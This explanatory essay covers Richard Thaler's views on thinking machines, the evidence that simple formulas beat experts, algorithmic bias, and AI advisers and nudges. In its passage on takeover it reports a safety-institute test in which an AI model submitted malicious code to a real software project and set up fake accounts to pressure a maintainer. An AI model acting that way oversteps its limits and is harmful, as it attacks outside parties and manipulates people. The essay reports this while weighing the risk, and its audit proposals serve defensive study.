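In January 2015 Edge published nearly 200 answers to the question "What do you think about machines that think?" MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015) reproduces the prompt, which mentioned superintelligence and its possible threat to human existence.

Thaler began his answer for Edge with two jokes. The first came from his friend and mentor Amos Tversky, who, when asked about artificial intelligence, replied that he knew little about it because his specialty was natural stupidity. The second came from the Israeli diplomat Abba Eban, when someone asked him whether Israel would move to a five-day week. Israelis nominally worked five and a half days a week but spent much of that time in coffee houses. Eban suggested starting with four days and going from there.

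Thaler wrote that, like Tversky, he knew more about natural stupidity than about artificial intelligence, so he had "no basis for forming an opinion" on whether machines can think or whether their thoughts would be dangerous. He described the Flash Crash of 2010, when badly designed trading programs sent share prices plunging for a few minutes, as artificial stupidity. He said that as long as people write programs, somebody will sometimes leave out an important safeguard.

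He then wrote that fears of computers taking over the world were "premature". He was more disturbed that people refuse to let computers do jobs that simple models already do better. He ended by suggesting, in Eban's spirit, that we go one step at a time and see whether people will trust computers with the easy decisions.

Thaler's verdict fits poorly with his disclaimer, because a person with no basis for judging whether thinking machines would be dangerous has little basis for calling the fear of them premature. The best way to reconcile the two is to read the verdict as a claim about people. If people won't let a formula choose a job candidate, they are unlikely to give machines control of the world any time soon. Thaler was well qualified to make that argument, but it works only if machines need our permission to take over and people remain reluctant to give it.

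His account of how programs fail also fits trading software better than systems that learn from data. Answering the same question in *We Built Them, But We Don't Understand Them*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2015) pointed out that programmers understand each step such a system takes, but it takes billions of them. It can therefore behave badly even if nobody forgot a line of code.

### Why a formula can beat an expert

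Thaler's evidence came from research on simple statistical models, a literature he associated with the psychologist Robyn Dawes. These models are fixed formulas that combine a few measured facts into a prediction, with no expert adjusting the result. Paul Meehl reviewed the early studies in 1954 and found that formulas generally did better than clinicians.

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that a formula can beat human judges even if its weights aren't carefully chosen. At the University of Oregon, he compared two predictions of how professors would later rate graduate students. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the professors' ratings, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect. An equally weighted sum of test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the college had a correlation of 0.48. The committee's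 figure is based on only 23 students, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But equal weights also beat the average judge in all four of the other studies Dawes tabulated.

His explanation is that people are good at choosing which facts matter but bad at combining them. Experts know whether each fact counts for or against a prediction. But they weigh the facts inconsistently, giving grades great importance in one case and little in the next, whereas a formula applies the same weights to every case.

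Suppose an employer has a test with an average score of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, a work sample with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and course grades with an average of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The employer can put the scores on the same scale by subtracting that measure's average from each score and dividing by its standard deviation, and can then add up the results.

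| Applicant | Test | Work sample | Grades | Standardized scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 7 | 3.2 | 1.5 + 1.0 + 0.5 | 3.0 |
| B | 55 | 9 | 2.8 | −0.5 + 2.0 − 0.5 | 1.0 |
| C | 65 | 4 | 3.6 | 0.5 − 0.5 + 1.5 | 1.5 |

Applicant A wins, even if the employer doubles the weight on any one score. Applicant B wins only if the work sample counts more than three times as much as each of the other scores. A manager who has just seen B's brilliant work sample may weight it that heavily without noticing.

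Adding scores also makes the prediction more accurate. If each of *m* scores correlates with job performance at *r*, and their average correlation with one another is *c*, the total correlates with performance at *mr* / √(*m* + *m*(*m* − 1)*c*). For three scores with *r* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.2, this is 0.44. Finding the ideal weights usually adds little accuracy. In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, Wainer (1976) proved that equal weights lose almost no accuracy under very general conditions.

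Thaler wrote that a simple model beats a leading expert at "virtually any routine decision making task", which goes further than the evidence allows. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behavior and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and experts in 6% to 16%. In most of the rest, the two were about equally accurate. These results still make a strong case for formulas, because when both methods are equally accurate, the cheaper one is preferable.

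### Job interviews

Thaler's main example was hiring. He wrote that interviews are "nearly useless" for predicting how well someone will do a job, and that they persist because interviewers are sure they learn a lot from them. Grove and colleagues' results give him some support, because clinicians did worse relative to formulas when the evidence included interviews.

Later research suggests that it depends on the interview. In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same planned questions and the interviewer scores the answers against a set standard. An unstructured interview is closer to a conversation. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) re-examined decades of evidence on hiring methods and found that researchers had often adjusted their correlations too far upward. Researchers had made these adjustments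 because employers can observe only the people they hired, who may differ less from one another than applicants do.

The revised correlation with job performance is 0.19 for unstructured interviews and 0.42 for structured ones, the highest of any method on the list. If scores follow a bell curve, an employer who takes the higher-scoring of two random applicants will pick the better worker about 56% of the time with an unstructured interview and 64% with a structured one. Thaler was close to right about unstructured interviews but wrong about structured ones. But a structured interview works partly because it resembles Dawes's method. The interviewer collects the facts, and a fixed scoring rule limits how he or she can use them.

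Software can now conduct the interview as well. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. They thank Thaler, among other colleagues, for comments. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardized test. Of the applicants the AI interviewed, 9.73% received offers, against 8.70% of those who spoke to a person, although the firm's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. Applicants in the AI group were also 17% more likely to get a job and stay at least a month.

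Much of that 17% comes from the extra offers. Among people who accepted an offer, those the AI had interviewed were 6% more likely to be working there a month later. In their 2026 revision, Jabarian and Henkel also found no decline in the productivity of the people hired. This is good evidence that the AI collected useful information, which it did partly by running more consistent interviews. The study did not test Thaler's claim that a formula chooses better than a person, because people still chose whom to hire.

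### Prejudice in formulas

Thaler also wrote that interviews allow prejudice, whereas statistical models favor no college or ethnic group and cannot detect good looks. However, a model trained on past decisions can learn the prejudice in them. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring program, trained on ten years of applications mostly from men, that marked down résumés containing the word "women's".

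A model can also go wrong by predicting the wrong thing. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer, Sendhil Mullainathan and two colleagues studied a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted medical costs as a stand-in for illness. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

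Mullainathan's conclusion in the *New York Times*, that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people, partly supports Thaler's point. He and Marianne Bertrand had needed to send out thousands of fictitious résumés to detect prejudice among employers, and they still could not say how to fix it. The hospital program's bias was visible in its records, and changing what the program predicted would have removed much of it. But outsiders can do this kind of analysis only if they can get the data.

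Even a formula with no sign of prejudice may select fewer people from some groups. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report that the average gap between white and Black Americans is 0.79 standard deviations on tests of cognitive ability and 0.54 on tests of job knowledge. It is 0.32 in unstructured interviews and 0.23 in structured ones. An employer who replaced interviews with a formula based on those tests could therefore hire fewer Black applicants.

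### Tumors and fourth downs

Thaler included judging how severe a tumor is in his list of tasks that models do better. Dawes describes a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn in which specialists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They recorded several features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity. The ratings did not predict how long patients lived, but a formula using the recorded features did. The formula still needed the specialists to record the features.

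The best recent evidence also comes from doctors and computers working together. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* the results of a Swedish trial of AI-supported breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common, though this could be due to chance. The trial supports using computers in the clinic, but it did not test AI alone, and the software was far more complicated than the formulas Dawes had in mind.

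Thaler complained that football coaches ignored good advice. A team has four attempts, called downs, to advance ten yards. On the fourth it can kick the ball away or "go for it", which leaves the opponent with the ball in a better position if the attempt fails. The Berkeley economist David Romer showed in 2006 that teams kick far too often. When his analysis favored going for it, teams kicked about nine times in ten. Thaler wrote in 2015 that coaches had not changed at all since then, although the *New York Times* had a program that calculated the right choice for every fourth down.

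Coaches did change soon afterward. Teams went for it on roughly one in eight fourth downs in the mid-2010s and roughly one in five by the early 2020s. Thaler was right that experts can ignore a good model for a decade, even with millions of dollars at stake, but his example no longer shows that they will keep ignoring it.

### Reluctance and takeover

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, Thaler's co-author on the draft study, published a paper on this reluctance, which they called algorithm aversion. The term means reluctance to rely on a formula or program even when it predicts better than a person. In their experiments, people who had watched a formula make mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even if they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. Decades earlier, Dawes had come across a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor that stopped using a diagnostic formula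 because it made obvious errors, although no clinician had ever matched its accuracy.

More than a billion people now use AI, though chatbots make obvious errors too. In a 16-country Gallup study, reported by *404 Media* in November 2026, 68% of people aged 15 to 22 had asked AI for advice. That is hard to reconcile with a general aversion to algorithms, but people who ask for advice still make the decision themselves. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, 78% of applicants who had a choice picked the AI interviewer, knowing that a human would make the hiring decision. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between hypothetical hiring systems. Human involvement mattered more to them than any feature of the procedure. People seem much more willing to talk to a machine than to let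 it make the final decision about them.

That remaining reluctance is not enough to support Thaler's argument about takeover. Slow adoption limits the harm a dangerous system could do by keeping it away from anything important, but we can learn little from it about how the system would behave once it had access. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, although nobody outside the test had agreed to trust the model with anything. The institute reported in October that no harm resulted. It had run the test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, so the incident does not show how often such things happen in ordinary use. But when the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the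 rate of attacks did not fall.

Some AI experts are much more worried than Thaler was. *Forbes Australia* reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, said at the same event that nobody knows how to keep superintelligence under control. The draft study is a reason to be careful with confident expert forecasts, including these, but not a reason to prefer Thaler's 2015 forecast, which he made after saying he had no basis for one.

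## The Nobel Prize and AI as an adviser, 2017 to 2026

Thaler alone won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in October 2017. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences honored his work on limited rationality (including mental accounting and the endowment effect), social preferences (people's concerns about fairness and about what others get) and lack of self-control (including the conflict between planner and doer).

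At the press conference, a reporter asked Thaler how he would spend the prize money, and he answered that he would spend it "as irrationally as possible". According to Chicago Booth Review, he later told an audience that the question makes no sense to an economist, because money has no labels and nobody can say which dollar paid for a new car.

### Snow shovels and fairness

The Academy's main example of social preferences was the Canadian telephone polls in which most people objected to a higher price for snow shovels after a storm. In the same polls, 79% accepted a grocer charging 30 cents more for lettuce because the wholesale price had risen by 30 cents. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler concluded that people feel entitled to the usual price and think a firm is entitled to its usual profit, so they accept a shop passing on a higher cost but object if it takes advantage of a shortage.

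In standard theory, raising the price of shovels does some good because the shovels go to the people who will pay the most. Thaler told Ferriss, in *Nick Kokonas and Richard Thaler, Nobel Prize Laureate*, that business students are the only group who see nothing wrong with the increase. He also tried to persuade Uber to cap its surge prices. He said that if the company had existed on September 11, 2001 and had charged $5,000 for a ride out of New York, it would have been finished within minutes.

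Survey respondents had no money at stake, so the three also ran an experiment with money. Students could split $20 evenly with a stranger or keep $18 and give the stranger $2, and the stranger could not refuse. About three-quarters chose the even split. In a second stage, students could share $12 equally with someone who had been greedy or $10 equally with someone who had been fair. About three-quarters gave up the extra dollar to avoid the greedy person.

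In the related ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the offer, and then both get nothing. Thaler told Mounk that people usually reject offers below 20%, and that multiplying the stakes by ten or a hundred changes nothing. The claim about stakes is too strong, because there is a limit to how much people will pay to punish unfairness. In a 2011 experiment in northeast India, Steffen Andersen and colleagues raised the stakes a thousandfold, and almost nobody turned down even a low offer at the highest level.

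### The Winner's Curse

Thaler became an emeritus professor on July 1, 2025, and no longer teaches. He told Ferriss that he still goes to workshops and divides his time between Chicago and Berkeley. That fall he and Alex Imas, an economist at Chicago Booth, published *The Winner's Curse*, an update of a 1992 book of the same name that collected his "Anomalies" columns.

Thaler demonstrates the winner's curse by auctioning a jar of coins to a class. If the jar holds $75, the average bid is lower, perhaps $40, but the winner almost always pays more than $75.

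This happens because the winner tends to be the bidder with the highest estimate. Suppose each estimate can be off by up to $30 in either direction, with all errors equally likely. The highest of *n* estimates will then exceed the true value by an average of 30(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) dollars. With 4 bidders that is $18, so if they all bid their own estimates, the winner pays about $93 for $75 in coins. With 20 bidders the winner pays about $102, and with 40 about $104. A rational agent would therefore bid less when more people join the auction, but Thaler said in Kawasaki's *How Behavioral Economics Shapes Our World with Richard Thaler and Alex Imas* that the intuitive response is to bid more.

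The curse applies to things that are worth the same to every bidder, such as oil. Engineers at Atlantic Richfield discovered it when they noticed that the drilling sites they won held less oil than their geologists had predicted. They published an article about it. Thaler thinks this may have been their best strategy, because rivals who read the article would lower their bids too, without an illegal agreement to bid less.

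Imas told Kawasaki that all the original experiments in the book replicate, and the two have put the replications online. Thaler went further, telling Mounk that behavioral economics has had no replication crisis. But he chose these anomalies for his columns partly because the evidence for them was already good, so they should hold up better than average. In 2016 Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 18 laboratory experiments from two leading economics journals. Eleven replicated, and the effects averaged about two-thirds of their original size.

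The book also claims that professionals make the same mistakes as students. Thaler's favorite example is golf. Only the total number of strokes matters, so a putt for par (the expected score for the hole) is worth as much as a putt for birdie (one stroke better). In 2011 Devin Pope and Maurice Schweitzer analyzed about 2.5 million putts by professionals and found that the players made birdie putts about two percentage points less often than similar par putts. Missing par feels like a loss, so the players seem to try harder to avoid it.

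Imas's own example is a study in which he and his colleagues found that managers of large portfolios were good at choosing stocks to buy but bad at choosing which to sell. They would have done better by selling holdings at random. Imas told Kawasaki that managers focus mostly on buying and that they sell the stocks they are least attached to, which he compares to the endowment effect. If inattention is the main reason they sell badly, though, the study is evidence of a costly mistake but not of loss aversion.

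### How general is loss aversion?

Thaler told Kawasaki that people are now hardwired to be more sensitive to losses than to gains, though he did not claim to know how that came about. According to Chicago Booth Review, he also said that loss aversion exists everywhere, with small differences between cultures. Other researchers doubt that it is so universal.

In 2018 David Gal and Derek Rucker argued that much of the classic evidence for loss aversion has a simpler explanation. The owner of a mug, for example, may keep it out of inertia rather than because giving it up hurts. Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart had shown in 2015 that the results also depend on the range of gains and losses in an experiment. Researchers often offer gambles with gains of up to $40 and losses of up to $20. A $15 loss is then near the top of its range while a $15 gain is near the bottom, which may be why the loss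 seems bigger. When Walasek and Stewart made the ranges equal, loss aversion disappeared, and when they made the range of losses wider than the range of gains, it reversed.

Surveys of the American public by Jonathan Chapman and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the idea that loss aversion is hardwired. About half the population was loss tolerant, and many people accepted gambles that lose money on average.

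The average effect is nonetheless well supported. In 2024 Alexander Brown and colleagues combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found that losses weighed about 1.96 times as much as gains, almost exactly the "twice as much" that Thaler and Kahneman reported in 1991. But most of those estimates came from the kind of experiment that Walasek and Stewart criticized. Loss aversion is a good guess about an average group in a familiar setting, but individuals vary so much that an adviser that assumed everybody weighed losses twice as heavily as gains would give many of its clients the wrong advice.

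### Forty-eight health plans

When Thaler talked to Mounk in December 2025, he used health insurance to show why people need advisers. An American company had let about 25,000 employees build their own plans by choosing the deductible (what the patient pays before the insurance starts paying) and three other features, which made 48 combinations possible. More than half chose a dominated option, one that is worse than another available option whatever happens. Thaler said the average household spent at least $400 too much.

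Here is a simplified example. After the deductible, both plans pay for everything.

| Medical bills in the year | Total cost of plan A ($2,000 premium, $500 deductible) | Total cost of plan B ($1,200 premium, $1,000 deductible) |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2,000 | $1,200 |
| $750 | $2,500 | $1,950 |
| $1,000 or more | $2,500 | $2,200 |

Plan A costs every employee, healthy or sick, at least $300 more, because its premium is $800 higher and its lower deductible saves at most $500. A program can find every such plan by comparing the costs of all 1,128 pairs of plans at each level of medical bills, and it needs no information about the employee.

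Thaler's explanation is that people don't solve complicated problems. He would have removed the dominated plans from the menu. The company offered a default plan, but few people took it. He suspects that the menu of options nudged people to put together their own plans.

Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Justin Sydnor, who published the study in 2017, reached a somewhat different conclusion. In follow-up experiments, they found that many people did not understand how insurance works and chose badly even from short menus, so the size and complexity of the menu were not the main problem. Removing dominated plans would still have saved these employees money. A shorter menu would not help them choose among the remaining plans, but an adviser might.

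### An adviser like GPS

Thaler told Mounk that he would like the rest of life to be more like walking around a strange city with GPS. He suggested that an employee could give ChatGPT the list of health plans, and said that a good AI would start by eliminating the dominated options. This resembles the choice engine he proposed in 2013, but a chatbot can read an ordinary benefits page, so companies do not need to publish their data in a standard form.

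Thaler had two reservations. One was that AI can hallucinate, or state false things as fact. If a chatbot misreads a $1,000 deductible as $100, it can do all the arithmetic correctly and still recommend the wrong plan. The other was that the chatbot would need to know a lot about the person's preferences, and he would want it to ask him the right questions. A friend of his had let ChatGPT read all his emails to help him become a better version of himself.

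Preferences start to matter once the dominated plans are gone. Suppose plan C has a $900 premium and a $3,000 deductible. It costs less than plan B for anyone with medical bills under $1,300 and more for anyone with bills above that, by as much as $1,700. The right choice depends on the person's health and ability to pay a $3,000 bill.

Thaler said that choosing health insurance is no harder than finding a route from New York to Chicago. The arithmetic is no harder, but an employee may never notice that a plan is bad, while a driver knows the destination and finds out on arrival whether the directions were right. Even GPS directions depend on choices made for the user. Thaler thinks Google's engineers have moved toward routes with fewer turns, which he likes because he doesn't want to make twelve turns to save a minute.

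Thaler said he was not qualified to talk about regulating AI and that Mounk should interview Imas, who "knows a thousand times more about AI than me". But he insisted that AI must be "auditable", by which he meant that people can give it tests and see what it does. This is a modest demand, because testers need only enough access to run the tests, not an understanding of how the model works inside.

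Thaler's co-authors have written much more on the subject than he has. Sunstein argued in 2024 that AI-powered choice engines could make up for missing information and for biases such as ignoring future costs. He also warned that the engines might be biased themselves or serve the interests of whoever runs them. Imas studies the economics of AI. In a 2025 paper with Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra, he had people write instructions for AI agents that then negotiated for them. The results depended on who wrote the instructions, which suggests that some people will get more out of an AI adviser than others.

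Thaler's other recent remarks on AI were asides. He told Kawasaki that AI and Bitcoin mining together use enormous amounts of power. He told his Chicago audience that the grand theory of human behavior might turn out to be asking a chatbot what will happen, and added, "That's not really a theory." In a February 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), the host, Jon Stewart, brought up AI and its demand for energy, while Thaler talked about GPS.

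He also told Kawasaki that the agents in economic models are like what AI might become "if we program the AIs to be jerks". He meant that the agents in those models are selfish, very smart and as fast as a computer. A rational agent would ignore a default that contained no useful information, but the AI agents that researchers have tested do not.

### AI agents and nudges

In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) gave language models a game that psychologists had designed for people. The player chooses a basket containing several kinds of prize, each worth a different number of points. The contents are hidden, and the player spends points to look at them before choosing. In some rounds, the game offers the basket with the most prizes as a default.

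The default is often a good choice, but not always. Suppose prize X is worth 5 points and prize Y is worth 25. A basket with 9 X and 3 Y holds 12 prizes worth 120 points. One with 2 X and 7 Y holds only 9 prizes but is worth 185 points.

The detailed figures come from an earlier version of the study, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), which tested eight models that are now old. People chose the default basket 51% of the time when nothing marked it as the default and 88% when the game offered it as the default. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku chose it essentially every time it was offered that way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose it 89% to 91% of the time, close to the rate for people.

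Four of the models scored well by following the default, averaging about 180 of a possible 184 points, against 175 for people. But the models did worse than people when the game began by suggesting a basket picked at random. People took that suggestion 37% of the time and the models between 62% and 99%. In those rounds people averaged 172 points and the models between 137 and 159, compared with about 150 for choosing blindly.

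In the 2026 version, Cherep and colleagues report that newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, partly reduce the effect but use substantially more computing power.

*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in a simulated online grocery store. The agents chose between two products in each of six categories, making 21,600 choices in all. Without a nudge, they picked the target product half the time, as the design ensured. When the store preselected it, they picked it 92% of the time, or 86% with reasoning set to high. When a label said it had the highest customer satisfaction, they picked it 96% of the time, or 98% with high reasoning.

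These results are less worrying than they look, because the agents were told to choose their preferred products and knew nothing about what the shopper liked. A satisfaction rating is a sensible reason to choose one carton of milk over another, and accepting a default does little harm when the shopper has no preference. The experiment shows that a store can easily steer an agent that knows nothing about its user, but not that it could steer one whose user had asked for the cheapest milk.

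Sellers may already be adapting to AI shoppers. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Ethayarajh and Frey (2026) define a "mecha-nudge" as a change in presentation that influences AI agents without making the choice harder for people. They studied more than six million listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers, and measured how much each listing's text helped an AI model predict whether an agent would select the product. After the release of ChatGPT, this measure rose by 0.143 bits, over 40% of the largest increase possible.

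According to Chicago Booth's *The Quiet Rewrite*, the measure jumped after ChatGPT came out, dipped, and rose again in 2024 when ChatGPT began searching live web pages. It hardly changed for art and collectibles, where buyers dislike signs of AI. The timing fits sellers writing for machines, but sellers who had ChatGPT write their descriptions could have produced much of the same pattern, since they too would have used it less for art. The study is good evidence that listings have become easier for AI to use, but weak evidence that sellers meant to influence AI.

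### What an audit would have to measure

PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* reports that some models in Cherep and colleagues' game matched people's scores by blindly following nudges that happened to be good. An audit that only counted good recommendations would miss this problem. For example, an adviser that always recommends the default would score 90% if the default were best in 90% of the test cases. In a shop where the seller sets the default to the most profitable product, the same adviser could be wrong nearly every time.

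Auditors could catch this by changing only how the options are presented, while keeping the options and the customer the same. They could make each health plan the default in turn, shuffle the order and rename the plans. The recommendation should stay the same, and the share of cases in which it changes measures how easily a seller could steer the adviser. Auditors would need to exclude cues that carry real information, such as genuine customer ratings, because a good adviser should respond to those.

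Auditors should also keep the menu the same and change the customer. An adviser that recommends plan C to a healthy person with savings should not recommend it to someone with a chronic illness and no savings. If the adviser lacks this information about a customer, it should ask for it, and auditors can count how often it does. They can test for hallucination by checking every premium and deductible it mentions against the plan documents. Dominated plans make a particularly useful test, because recommending one is a mistake whatever the customer prefers. For other mistakes, auditors can calculate how much the advice would cost each customer compared with the best plan.

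*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) argues that people who delegate decisions to an agent must be able to predict what it will do. One round of testing cannot guarantee that for long, because companies update their models and sellers rewrite their pages. Auditors would have to repeat the tests on the version people are using, with sets of options taken from real shops.
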